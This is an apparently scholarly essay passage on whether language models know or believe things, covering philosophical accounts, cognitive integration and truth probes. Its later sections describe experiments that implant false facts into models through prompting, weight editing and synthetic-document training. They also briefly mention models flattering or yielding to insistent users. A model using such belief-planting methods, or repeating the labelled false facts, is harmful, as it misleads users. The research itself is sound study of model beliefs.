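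The wording may explain some of the other results. Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" put people off the prediction definition. They also did not tell respondents that Sartwell requires a true belief to fit with a whole system of beliefs, and his definition looks much weaker without that condition. The least popular definition comes from Timothy Williamson, who holds that knowledge is more basic than belief. Fierro and colleagues translate this for machines as having a claim in a "knowledge bank", which on one reading would mean that a model knows whatever it says. Williamson would reject that, since he holds that people can know only what is true.

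Most of the philosophers and computer scientists surveyed thought that non-human entities can know things, but they disagreed more about language models. Only 11 per cent of the philosophers said that these models know things now, and 54 per cent said that they don't. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 34 per cent saying yes and 31 per cent no. Twenty-four per cent of the philosophers and 55 per cent of the computer scientists said that language models could know things in theory.

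These figures come from a small group who, in 2024, were judging much weaker systems than those in use now. The 11 per cent is about six people. The rise between the two questions is probably more informative than any single figure, because it suggests that many who said no were objecting to the models of the day rather than to the idea of a machine that knows.

### Do language models believe anything?

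Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT has knowledge and beliefs in the full, ordinary sense. They observe that it answers people's questions correctly, and they add two principles. Anything that reliably gives right answers to a range of questions about a subject knows something about that subject, and anything that knows something also believes it. They conclude that ChatGPT knows and believes, for example, that platypuses are mammals.

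Cappelen and Dever offer these principles as guides to evidence, not as definitions of knowledge and belief, so Blockhead, an imagined machine that answers without knowing, is not a counterexample. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude that he is the murderer, even though he might be innocent. Likewise, the possibility of a machine like Blockhead does not show that ChatGPT is one. Cappelen and Dever also imagine Adam, who accepts that a chatbot has correctly told him the capital of Spain but denies that it knows. They ask why anybody sets exams if right answers are no sign of knowledge.

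Exams work because teachers know how students usually arrive at right answers, including by cheating, and design the exams accordingly. Right answers from a language model are harder to interpret, partly because the model may have been trained on the questions. Cappelen and Dever can accept this, since they allow specific evidence to defeat their principles. But a right answer from a machine is then weaker evidence of knowledge than the same answer from a student, until someone has ruled out the more likely ways the machine could be right without knowing.

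Their account of justification is more adventurous. ChatGPT knows that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, but its evidence can't simply be that this was in the training text, because the model did not understand English at that stage. They suggest that the model's trained inclination to say "Ulaanbaatar" is itself evidence for the model, much as a sentence's sounding right is evidence for an English speaker that it is grammatical. But a sense of grammar trained on English speakers' usage can hardly be far wrong, because that usage largely determines what is grammatical. It does not determine the capital of Mongolia, and a model trained on a popular mistake will be just as inclined to repeat it.

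Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, deny that language models have any of the three ingredients of justified true belief. They define belief as a mental state that only humans and some animals have. They argue that machines have no mental states, so crediting a machine with belief is a category mistake. They also say that a model's reasoning steps show how it formed an answer but not why the answer is right, and that the model lacks the grounding in the real world needed to evaluate truth. They propose the term "knowledgeS" for the organised information that language models do have.

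This argument assumes most of its conclusion. If only humans and some animals can have beliefs by definition, no fact about a chatbot could show that it has them. The point about truth also fails, because the traditional account requires that the belief be true, and whether platypuses are mammals depends on facts about platypuses. Krzanowski and Lipińska agree with Paul that the traditional standard is human-centred, but they conclude that machines have something other than knowledge, whereas Paul prefers a less human-centred standard. They also concede that reliabilism allows for knowledge in animals and machines, but they do not pursue such alternatives, so their conclusion applies only to the traditional standard, on one understanding of belief.

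Zharov (2026) argues in *Turing Test as an Epistemological Trap*, drawing on virtue epistemology and mainly Zagzebski's version, that knowledge requires honesty, intellectual courage, humility and a love of truth. Zharov finds the opposite vices in language models, which invent facts, give in to insistent users and write about obscure medical protocols as confidently as about the capital of France. Zharov doesn't think better behaviour in later models would help, because a model that has learned to say "I don't know" does so because its training penalised errors, whereas an honest person does so because she values the truth. Zharov adds that a model can't show us its real reasons or take responsibility for a mistake, since it may apologise to one user and then make the same mistake with the next.

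Tests can measure how often models invent facts or yield to pressure, which varies between models and can change with training. Requiring a good motive for knowledge is a matter of principle, but it excludes too much. A bored commuter who glances out of the window knows that it is raining, whether or not he cares about truth. Psychologists have also found that mood, and whether everyone else in the room agrees, affect what people believe. If knowledge required steady intellectual virtue, people would know much less than they think. Zharov cites Sosa in support, but Sosa counts good eyesight and memory as intellectual virtues, and neither needs a motive.

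Zharov also disagrees with Cappelen and Dever about what training leads a model to aim at. Zharov says that a model in a Turing test aims to be convincing, and will invent a date or a childhood memory if that helps. Cappelen and Dever say that a model aims at truth because it learned from the writing of millions of people who were mostly trying to say true things. Each description fits part of training. When people rank a model's answers, they may reward flattery, but when a program checks its solutions to mathematical problems, only correct ones earn the reward. The same model could therefore aim at truth when it does algebra and still flatter someone who asks about their novel.

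The main disagreement is over whether a long record of right answers is good evidence that a machine knows something. Cappelen and Dever say it is, unless somebody finds a specific reason for doubt. Krzanowski and Lipińska think no record could be long enough, because a machine is not the kind of thing that can have beliefs. Zharov thinks a system with no interest in the truth could build up the same record. Cappelen and Dever's position is the strongest, because it allows investigation to change the verdict. However, their method is less safe when its conclusions go far beyond what has been observed. When a critic objects that desire requires pleasure, they are willing to conclude that language models feel pleasure. A reader can accept that a chatbot knows about platypuses without accepting that conclusion.

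### Matching the standard to the purpose

John Greco suggests that what counts as knowing varies with people's interests. To say that somebody knows something is partly to explain why they are right, and explanations depend on what we want to find out. A teacher explaining to a student why he failed will mention the classes he missed, not the difficulty of the subject, because the student could have attended the classes. Philosophers dispute whether the meaning of "know" shifts like this. Even if it doesn't, people can have different reasons for asking what a machine knows, and those reasons favour different standards.

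To decide whether to trust an answer, a person mostly needs to know how reliable the system is on questions of that kind. Paul's standard is enough for this. A pharmacist can use software to check a dose even if the software has no love of truth. When mistakes could do serious harm, it also helps if the system can identify its doubtful answers, as it could with reflective knowledge. Reasons for an answer are useful to people who can check them.

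A standard of knowledge meant to explain behaviour needs to include belief and its connections to other beliefs. Fierro and colleagues ask whether a model can really know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it doesn't know that he lives in Miami. If the first fact has no effect on the model's other answers, crediting the model with that knowledge lets us predict almost nothing beyond the one reply. Truth matters less, since a false belief explains behaviour as well as a true one. A model that believes whales are fish, for example, will make a predictable series of mistakes.

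Virtue reliabilism is the best standard for giving credit, because it requires that the system's own ability explain its success. Instrumental knowledge is too easy to have, since Blockhead has it without deserving credit for its answers. Zagzebski's standard is stricter than credit requires, because an archer can deserve credit for a bullseye while thinking only of the prize money. Under virtue reliabilism, the model knows that platypuses are mammals if it can dependably recall or work out which animals are mammals, and this ability is why it said yes. If it would also have said that ducks are mammals, it doesn't know that platypuses are.

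## What cognitive integration requires

Virtue reliabilists hold that knowledge comes from the knower's own ability, so they must explain which reliable processes count as abilities. Philosophers have imagined several people whose beliefs are reliably formed but still don't seem to be knowledge. Palermos argues in *Knowledge and Cognitive Integration* that a process must cooperate with the rest of the knower's mind to count as an ability, and that this one condition explains why these people lack knowledge.

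### Reliable methods that don't give knowledge

Palermos adapts a story by Duncan Pritchard in which Hercules forms his beliefs about the weather by tossing a drachma. Heads means sunny, tails means cloudy, and if the coin lands on its edge, he believes that it is raining. Zeus changes the weather to match each toss to spare him embarrassment, so Hercules is never wrong. Palermos says that the fit between belief and fact runs in the wrong direction. Someone who knows that it is raining believes it because it is raining, but here it rains because Hercules believes it. If Zeus stopped helping, Hercules would often be wrong, even though he would form his beliefs in the same way. A program that recommends shares could be in a similar position if its tips came true because so many people followed them.

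John Greco describes someone with a rare brain lesion that makes him believe he has a brain lesion. The direction of fit is right this time, because the lesion causes the belief. But suppose he has had no scan or symptoms, so the belief is unconnected to anything else he believes. Palermos calls such a process strange, meaning that it is at odds with the rest of the man's mind and that he would reject the belief if he were trying to get things right. Eyesight isn't strange in this sense, even to people who can't explain how it works. Not everyone agrees that the man lacks knowledge, and Palermos mentions an anonymous reviewer who insisted that the lesion could provide it.

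Greco's careless mathematics student picks the correct method for an exam problem on a whim. The method is reliable and not strange, but her use of it is fleeting, and she could just as easily have picked a wrong one. If she had habitually used it on problems of that kind, she would have had a chance to learn where it fails.

Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp is a harder case. He has a device in his head, the "tempucomp", that gives him reliably true beliefs about the temperature, but he doesn't know that it is there (Sankey, 2022, *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue*). His beliefs respond to the facts, unlike those of Hercules, and he forms them in the same way every time, unlike the student. They strike him as odd, but he accepts them and never checks a thermometer. He lacks any connection between the device and the rest of what he knows.

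People's verdicts on Truetemp are not very stable. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008), in *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, found that people were less willing to say that he knew the temperature just after reading about a clear case of knowledge. *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties* objects that the story leaves out too much, and compares him with real people who have acquired new perceptual faculties. If people have to learn to use a new sense, it may no longer be cut off from the rest of their minds by the time it gives them reliable beliefs. So these stories can't settle whether knowledge requires cognitive integration without an explanation of why being cut off should matter.

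### Palermos's argument

The explanation starts from a problem David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. Nobody can show that the senses are reliable, or that the future will resemble the past, without already assuming something of the kind. If knowing that it is raining required such a proof, nobody would know it. Greco concludes that knowledge can rest on reliable evidence even if the knower can't prove that the evidence is reliable.

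However, Truetemp and the other cases suggest that a knower must also be sensitive in some way to whether the evidence is reliable. This sensitivity can't be a further belief about reliability, or Hume's problem would return. Greco finds it in people's habits instead. A woman sees a cat asleep on the couch and believes that it is there. When something that might be a mouse flashes across the floor, she waits for a better look before she believes anything. She can treat the two sights differently without having any opinion about her eyesight. Greco uses "cognitive character" to mean the stable, reliable habits that a person shows when she is trying to get things right, and he holds that a belief must come from this character to count as knowledge.

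Palermos adds an account of how the habits work together. Pritchard (2018), in *Extended virtue epistemology*, describes the kind of cooperation both have in mind. What someone sees stirs a memory, and the memory changes where she looks next. If her eyes and her memory conflict, she may discount one of them, find an interpretation that fits both, or wait for more evidence. A fault in one process therefore tends to show up as a conflict with another.

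A person whose processes cooperate like this can trust them as long as nothing seems wrong. She doesn't need an argument that her eyes are working, because she would probably notice if they weren't. Palermos concludes that a process can give knowledge if and only if it is reliable and cooperates in this way with the rest of the knower's cognitive character. Familiarity and habit usually help a process become integrated, but Palermos does not strictly require either. A hypnotist could in principle make someone trust a new process in exactly the right circumstances.

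This condition applies to processes, and a process that meets it can still produce a correct answer by luck. The chatbot that consulted an encyclopedia after a prankster had swapped two entries might have been excellent at checking its sources and still have been right by luck. Even if a system is well integrated, a judge still has to ask whether its ability explains the answer in question.

### When the absence of doubt counts

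The weak point in the argument is the step from "nothing seems wrong" to "I may trust this". Laurence BonJour's character Norman is reliably clairvoyant but has no evidence for or against clairvoyance in general or his own powers. He finds himself believing, correctly, that the President is in New York. Nothing seems wrong to Norman, yet from his point of view the belief looks no better than a guess.

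Palermos (2021), in *System Reliabilism and basic beliefs*, replies that Norman has no doubts because he is unable to have any. If Norman seems to hear footsteps in a dark alley, he can turn round, see nobody and decide he was mistaken. None of his senses can correct his clairvoyance in this way. Even his memory, which ought to mark the experience as unfamiliar, has no effect on it. Palermos calls Norman's belief blameless but not responsible, because a responsible belief must have survived when something could have overturned it.

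Breyer and Greco imagine another version of Norman, whose clairvoyance is well integrated with his other habits of thought, and they say that this Norman knows where the President is. Palermos assumes that this Norman could not have had any doubts either, and objects that crediting him with knowledge ignores the widely shared intuition that such a person doesn't know. The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. If good integration means that a newspaper photograph of the President in Ohio would make Norman think again, he is able to doubt his visions and Palermos has little reason to deny him knowledge. If it means only that he acts confidently on his visions, he has no better claim to knowledge than the original Norman.

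Arithmetic shows why the ability to doubt matters. Suppose that a process gives the right answer in a proportion *r* of cases, that the rest of the system doubts a proportion *c* of its wrong answers, and that it also doubts a proportion *f* of its right ones. The chance that an answer is right, given that nothing in the system doubts it, is then:

P(right | no doubt) = r(1 − f) / [r(1 − f) + (1 − r)(1 − c)]

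If a process is right 90 times in 100, and the system catches eight of the ten mistakes without doubting any right answer, 92 answers go through and 90 of them are right, which is about 98 per cent. If it can't catch any mistakes, the figure stays at 90 per cent, and an answer is no more likely to be right because the system didn't doubt it. The same is true whenever the system doubts right and wrong answers at the same rate (*c* = *f*). For example, a system that expresses doubt about a random half of its answers is no more trustworthy when it sounds sure.

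A check is also of little use if it is prone to the same errors as the thing it checks. Wittgenstein gave the example of a man who buys several copies of the same morning paper to make sure that its reports are true. Memory can correct eyesight partly because the two usually go wrong for different reasons.

Some faults are hard to notice even with good checks. Naeem and Hauser (2024), in *Should We Discourage AI Extension?*, imagine a blind woman, Saira, who uses an earpiece that names the objects in front of her. After months of practice she no longer thinks about the device and is simply aware of a door or a chair. Then it starts to miss one table in every hundred. She may never find a pattern in errors that rare. But the fault can become obvious if the earpiece is silent in her own kitchen, where she knows there is a table, because that knowledge doesn't depend on what the device tells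 her at that moment. In an unfamiliar house, she would have had to bump into the table to notice the fault.

### What makes a state a belief

Palermos's condition concerns how a system checks its beliefs, so it presupposes that the system has beliefs. Philosophers of mind have asked what distinguishes beliefs from other states that carry information.

*Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (Stich, 1978) compares beliefs with the states that help to produce them. In one experiment by Béla Julesz, a person's two eyes see the same random pattern of dots, except that one patch is shifted sideways in one eye's copy. The person believes that the patch looks nearer or further away than the rest but can't say why. The visual system has measured the difference between the two images, but the person has no belief about it. Similarly, English speakers can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, using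 stored information about grammar that most of them can't state.

Stich gives two reasons for denying that these hidden states are beliefs. People normally have conscious access to their beliefs, and beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that people can use them in reasoning about almost anything. A man who believes that the bridge is closed can conclude that he will be late and that the café on the far bank will lose money. States of the visual system and the grammar system are largely isolated from such reasoning. A linguist's brain may store a certain rule of English while she believes that her rival's theory is false if English has that rule. She will not conclude that the theory is false until she discovers the rule by studying English.

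The two marks, conscious judgement and use in reasoning, don't always occur together. A later discussion that shares Stich's title, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a person who is disposed to judge consciously that a rule of syntax holds, and who believes that if it holds then Chomsky is mistaken, but who never draws the conclusion. Many people would say that she believes the rule holds and is being slow. If they are right, a conscious judgement can be a belief even when it is isolated from other beliefs. For machines, though, use in reasoning is the more practical mark, because researchers can test it without first deciding whether the machine is conscious.

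Gareth Evans's generality constraint, from 1982, requires a thinker to be able to recombine the parts of its thoughts. Anyone who can think that the kettle is hot and that the bath is full must also be able to think that the bath is hot and that the kettle is full. A creature that could represent heat only in kettles would not have the concept of heat. Even a system that can print any English sentence must show that it grasps what follows from the sentence, as a person who grasps that the bath is hot will test the water before getting in.

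These criteria apply only to what we want to say a system believes. If they required every state of the system to be available for reasoning, they would disqualify people, whose vision depends on measurements they know nothing about. Palermos's condition is still needed alongside these criteria. A conspiracy theorist may draw many conclusions from his belief that the Moon landings were faked, yet never count anything he learns as evidence against it. His belief combines freely with others but is badly integrated in Palermos's sense.

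### Integration in theories of consciousness

According to Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. When someone consciously sees a wasp, for example, her memory, speech and planning can all use the information. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the extent to which a system's parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. The theory measures this with a quantity called Φ (phi).

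Neither theory requires a system to get things right, so a system could satisfy either one and still fail Palermos's condition. A dreamer may have lunch with a grandmother who died years ago and see nothing odd in it. The experience is conscious, so on Baars's theory the brain is broadcasting it, but the dreamer's memory does not correct it. A large grid of very simple logic gates would have no beliefs to correct, yet it could have a high Φ, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has pointed out.

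A system could also meet Palermos's condition and still not be conscious according to these theories. Φ depends on how the hardware is wired, not on the program it runs, and defenders of integrated information theory expect ordinary digital computers to have very little of it. A program could therefore be very good at finding and correcting its own mistakes while running on a computer with almost no integrated information. A system could also pass corrections directly from one process to another without the broadcast to all the others that global workspace theory requires for consciousness.

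Someone might still think consciousness is necessary for belief. *The Mental Lives of Zombies* asks whether a creature with no capacity for consciousness could believe anything or reason at all. If it couldn't, and if machines aren't conscious, then a machine could have excellent error correction and still lack knowledge, because it had no beliefs rather than because its processes failed to cooperate.

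Integration has another meaning in the debate about whether devices can be parts of people's minds. Naeem and Hauser distinguish whether a device has become part of someone's mind from whether that person forms beliefs with it responsibly. Saira's earpiece might be part of her mind and still mislead her in ways she could not detect.

### How much the knower has to notice

Palermos writes that the knower must be able to "become aware" that a process is unreliable in certain circumstances. Clark (2015), in *What 'Extended Me' Knows*, argues that the knower doesn't need this awareness. Clark starts with Pritchard's character Temp, who reads a broken thermometer while a hidden helper adjusts the room to match it. Clark then imagines that the helper takes Wednesdays off. Temp might notice that his projects tend to fail on Wednesdays and stop trusting the thermometer on those days. Clark also introduces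 Temp2, who sees the word "Wednesday" on her computer on Wednesday mornings. Her brain gradually learns that the thermometer is a poor guide on those days, and she ignores it without realising that she does. If the helper began to take Tuesdays off instead, her brain would slowly adjust.

Clark's explanation draws on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and learns from its errors. In this theory, the brain also estimates how reliable each source is in the current conditions and gives less weight to vision in fog, for example. Clark considers this a basic form of good epistemic practice, although it is "sub-personal", meaning that parts of the brain do it without the person's involvement.

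Temp2 is an imperfect example because the room's temperature still follows the thermometer, so she has the same problem as Hercules. A better example is a woman whose working thermometer reads too high on sunny mornings because it is beside a window, and whose brain has learned to disregard it then. She seems to know the temperature on cloudy days, and it would be odd to deny her credit for this because she can't describe her habit. Greco's woman with the cat and the mouse might not be able to describe hers either.

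Naeem (2020), in *Is a subpersonal epistemology possible?*, objects that the brain estimates reliability at every level, including levels that deal with wavelengths of light and have nothing to do with belief. If integration required only such estimates, it would be everywhere. Naeem also argues that a mechanism inside someone can be sensitive to a fault in a process without enabling that person to use the process responsibly. Naeem imagines an advanced assistant, modelled on Amazon's Alexa, in a user's home, phone and car. If exchanges of information below the level of awareness were enough for knowledge, it would be hard to say where the user's knowledge stopped. Naeem therefore asks for some link, even a weak and indirect one, between the mechanisms and the whole person.

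A modest version of this demand seems right. It requires that when part of a system detects a fault, the detection changes what the system as a whole concludes or does. The woman with the thermometer meets this requirement because she stops relying on the readings. A machine would fail it if an internal signal marked an answer as doubtful and the machine asserted it confidently anyway. The system doesn't have to be conscious of the fault.

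Others require more of the knower. Clark reports that Pritchard once thought a person who acquires a new device in adulthood must form a view of its reliability before it can give her knowledge. Clark disagrees, citing patients with replacement lenses after cataract surgery, who may trust what they see immediately. Pritchard also allowed that a new device could be integrated more weakly if the person would respond to discrepancies between it and her other sources. In the 2018 paper, Pritchard requires conscious reflection only for intellectual virtues, such as the conscientiousness of a scientist who double-checks her data because she cares about the truth. Ordinary abilities such as eyesight can give knowledge without such reflection. According to *Belief Ownership without Authorship*, Breyer and Greco have a stricter requirement, that a knower must own her beliefs, which involves recognising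 herself as their source. This requires self-awareness, which a system could lack even if its processes corrected one another very well.

Conscious checking is useful even if it isn't required. If a calculator's answer is far from a person's rough estimate, she can ask whether the calculator is broken or she pressed the wrong key. As Clark points out, it is hard to see how anyone could do this without access to their own way of solving the problem. She can also teach others to make the same check. If she just automatically stopped trusting the calculator, she would avoid some errors but wouldn't find out which key she had pressed.

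### Knowledge from other people

Testimony is a problem for Palermos's condition because the reliability comes from somebody else. Pritchard's traveller Jenny, like Lackey's Morris, relies on a stranger's directions in an unfamiliar town. The stranger is not part of her cognitive character. She will probably never see him again, so her reliance on him looks as fleeting as the careless student's reliance on her method.

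Pritchard answers, in a passage Clark quotes, that Jenny is more careful than she appears. She would not have asked an obvious tourist or believed an obviously false answer. Her way of choosing and judging informants is a stable habit that draws on the rest of what she knows, and this habit is what has to be integrated. The student had no comparable habit of choosing methods. Pritchard therefore requires only that Jenny's success be creditable to her "to a significant degree", and drops the stronger demand that it be primarily hers.

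This answer works, but it makes the condition rather easy to meet. Jenny would notice if someone directed her to the Moon, but not if a polite liar sent her left instead of right. In terms of the formula, *c* is small and most of her reliability depends on the townspeople's honesty. Some virtue epistemologists therefore credit the whole network of speakers and hearers to which she belongs. Similarly, a machine that learns from text needn't verify everything it reads, but it must treat a satirical website differently from a medical handbook and reject a dose of forty kilograms even if the handbook recommends it.

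Jenny and the stranger exchange only a few words, whereas a couple trying to remember a holiday together may correct each other for ten minutes and end up with an account neither could have given alone. Palermos argues that such groups can have a cognitive character of their own. By the same standard, a team of AI agents would be integrated only if each agent's results could change the others' results.

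### People are not perfectly integrated either

The hollow-face illusion shows how uneven integration can be in people. Seen from behind at a modest distance, a mask appears to bulge outwards like a real face, because long experience of faces outweighs the visual evidence that it is hollow. Telling people that the mask is hollow doesn't usually make the illusion go away, so their experience of faces affects what they see but this knowledge does not. Jerry Fodor argued that much of perception works in modules that are closed to the rest of what a person knows. People can also sincerely say one thing while their behaviour suggests that they believe another. For example, someone on a glass walkway may insist it is safe and still cling to the rail.

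*Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that belief shouldn't require mental states to respond to evidence or combine in inference, because human mental states do both imperfectly. It recommends an account based on action instead. Stich had already conceded that people don't draw every inference open to them. If integration had to be complete, nobody would believe or know anything.

Cognitive integration doesn't have to be complete, since knowing a particular fact depends only on the processes that bear on that fact. People who look at the hollow mask don't usually end up believing that it bulges. They say that it looks convex but is hollow, so the correction reaches their belief but not their visual experience. Where no correction reaches the belief, people don't get credit for knowing either. Suppose an interviewer who dislikes an applicant's accent concludes that he would be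 bad at the job, and would have ignored any evidence to the contrary. Even if that conclusion is true, the interviewer doesn't know it.

A fair standard for a machine is therefore how well competent people integrate what they know about the same subject. Failing a machine for a lapse that most engineers would make would be unreasonable, and so would excusing a serious fault because people have faults of other kinds.

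### What an artificial system would have to do

Suppose the agent from earlier that works out safe loads for beams is usually right. To count as integrated on this subject, it would have to do the following at least about as dependably as a competent engineer.

1. Its answers follow the facts. It fails if someone changes the beam in the drawings from steel to softwood and the safe load stays the same.
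2. It has a stable way of choosing its method. It fails if it uses the right formula for one beam and a wrong one for a similar beam because the question had different wording.
3. Its other processes can catch a faulty result. It fails if the calculator returns a load heavier than the whole building and the agent passes this on.
4. Correction works in more than one direction. It fails if it always believes the calculator over its own estimate, or always the reverse, whatever the evidence.
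5. It doubts its wrong answers more often than its right ones. It fails if its warnings are equally common in both cases.
6. Its doubts affect what it does. It fails if it records that a measurement is probably wrong and then uses the measurement without comment.
7. It changes its mind in response to evidence. It fails if it gives up a correct figure merely because the user sounds annoyed.
8. It learns where a source is unreliable. It fails if a supplier's tables turn out to be wrong about oak several times and it either goes on trusting them about oak or stops trusting them about everything.
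9. It uses what it has found in other tasks. It fails if it establishes that the beam can hold two tonnes and later approves a plan to stand a three-tonne boiler on it.
10. It can recombine what it understands. It fails if it can reason about roofs under snow and shelves under books but can't work out what would happen to a shelf under snow.
11. The system under judgement does the correcting itself. It fails if the mistakes disappear only because an engineer outside that system removes them before anyone else sees the answers.

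## Testing whether a system's knowledge is integrated

An ordinary exam is a poor test of integration, because a model may give the right safe load for every beam and then approve a plan that exceeds one of those loads. A better test is to change something the system treats as true, then check what else changes and whether any other part of the system flags a conflict. Researchers have built several such tests, but most examine a language model without tools, so their results don't apply to an agent that can look things up.

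### Finding a belief inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for calling an internal state of a language model a belief. They look inside the model because they think its behaviour is a poor guide to what it believes. Economists can learn what people believe by offering them bets, but this method doesn't work for a language model because it can't collect winnings.

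The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program that takes a model's activations as it processes a sentence and estimates whether the model represents the sentence as true. To build a simple one, researchers collect the activations *h* for many sentences that they know to be true or false. They then choose a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 for the true sentences and close to 0 for the false ones. If this also works on sentences the probe has never met, the model's activations carry information that goes with truth.

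The criterion of accuracy requires that the beliefs a probe finds be mostly true on subjects where the model ought to be right. Coherence requires those beliefs to be logically consistent. A model that represents "Paris is in France" as true should represent "Paris is not in France" as false, and the same probe should work on "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work for cities, numbers and every other subject. The criterion of use requires the model to rely on the internal state the probe reads to produce its output. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

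A probe can be accurate without being coherent. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on plain statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", none of which contained the word "not", and on common facts the probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, about chance, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes were detecting something that goes with truth only in simple affirmative sentences. Coherence isn't enough by itself either, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could be just as consistent.

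Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by altering its activations. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it then picks the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. Real cases are harder to interpret. True beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker, so a researcher who doesn't know the model's goal can't always predict which answer should change.

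Uniformity is the most doubtful of the four criteria. In one study that Herrmann and Levinstein cite, the direction that separated true from false differed between positively and negatively worded statements about cities. They admit they want uniformity partly for convenience, since a model might track the truth in a piecemeal way that nobody can yet decode. A probe may therefore fail even when the model does track the truth. They also leave open whether a belief has to last, which matters for a system that talks to someone for weeks.

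### Planting a false fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) put false facts into a model and measured what they call belief depth. They count a fact as deeply believed if the model uses it in other tasks, maintains it when challenged and represents it internally the same way as facts it learned in the ordinary way. False facts are useful for this test because a model that applies a true fact may only be repeating an application from its training data.

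They used 24 false facts in four classes of plausibility. The most plausible concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS in January 2025. The second class covered believable events from before that date, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. "Subtle" facts were technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air. "Egregious" ones contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

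Slocum and colleagues implanted the facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time, and compared three methods:

- Prompting left the weights alone. Another model, Claude, wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions asserting the false fact, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- Surgical editing, with a technique called AlphaEdit, changed selected weights so that a subject led to a new completion, such as "450°F" in place of "350°F" after "The optimal temperature for cake baking is".
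- Document training continued the model's training on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other texts that took the false fact for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

### A cake at 450°F

One of the implanted facts was that professionals bake cakes at 450°F (230°C). Most cakes bake at about 350°F (175°C) and would burn at the higher temperature. The invented baking advice also included putting frozen butter in the batter. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a follow-up that reused some of the facts, lists the cake claim among the egregious ones.

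Slocum and colleagues tested whether the model used the temperature by giving it tasks that never mentioned the claim. Some tasks asked for smart oven software or a web page with a recipe. Others were less directly related, such as asking what safety rules a commercial bakery needs. The least directly related asked for rough numerical estimates, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Another model judged whether each response fitted 450°F or 350°F better, and the researchers excluded ambiguous responses.

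Next they tried to get the model to abandon the false claim. They told it that it had just been "finetuned on something false" and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the mistakes in a passage containing the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. They also implanted six facts in Qwen 3 32B, a model that reasons at length before answering, and made it reason for longer. In one case Qwen's reasoning ran to almost 1,000 tokens and mentioned that 350°F was the common advice, but it still concluded that 450°F was right. The models changed their position partway through their reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases.

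Finally, they looked at the activations. They trained an ordinary truth probe on general knowledge and applied it to the implanted claims. For a stricter probe, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and searched for any single direction that separated the false facts from the true ones. They included the true facts so that the probe couldn't succeed merely by detecting which facts came from invented documents.

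| Test | Prompting | Surgical editing | Document training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the false fact in other tasks | Usually, but less for egregious facts | Mostly not | Usually, but less for egregious facts |
| Keeps to it when challenged | Often gives it up | Performs poorly | Usually keeps to it, but less for egregious facts |
| Ordinary probe takes it for true | Usually, except for the most egregious | Performs poorly | Usually, except for the most egregious |
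| Stricter probe fails to detect it | Rarely | Rarely | For all the facts dated after the training data and 3 of 5 dated before |

Prompting did well on the first test and badly on the second, so a model's use of a claim in other tasks is weak evidence by itself that the model believes it. A model can also act on a claim it is only pretending to believe. Slocum and colleagues confirmed this by telling a model to pretend that a false fact was true. The model scored well on direct questions but did much worse when they asked it to examine its reasoning.

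### Why the methods differ

AlphaEdit treats part of the network as a store in which the representation of a subject retrieves a completion. It works best on short statements that link one thing to another. The false facts in this experiment were stories several paragraphs long, so Slocum and colleagues had to break them into single sentences before editing. When a sentence was as short as "The amendment passed by 52%–48%", the model couldn't connect it with the rest of the story. When they added enough context to identify the amendment, the edit became tied to the extra words as well as the subject. Making more versions of each edit didn't help consistently.

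An edit of this kind can change how the model completes a phrase about baking temperatures without affecting anything it has learned about burnt sugar, oven dials or timing. The comparison is a little unfair to surgical editing, which was designed to change single facts. But it shows that a model's answer to a question can change while the rest of what it has learned about the subject stays the same.

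Document training teaches a model a fact through many varied documents. When Slocum and colleagues replaced these with 40,000 paraphrases of one description, the model answered direct questions just as well but used the fact much less in indirectly related tasks. Asking only what temperature cakes bake at would not have revealed the difference between the two models.

The documents didn't need to be convincing. Replacing the famous people and institutions in them with fictional ones made little difference. Slocum and colleagues even put a notice at the top of every document warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, and the model still learned all but the egregious facts. When asked whether such documents were trustworthy, models easily spotted the notice. They could recognise a bad source, but this had little effect on what they learned from it. A person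 who read such a warning would at least be more careful. If a knower should treat a satirical website differently from a medical handbook, this is a serious failure of integration during training.

### Using a law and rejecting it

Gravity weakens with the square of distance, so doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the force, whereas the false inverse cube law would leave an eighth. After document training, the model used the false law to solve physics problems, and the law also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when Slocum and colleagues asked it to find the error in a passage stating the law, it correctly identified the law as the error.

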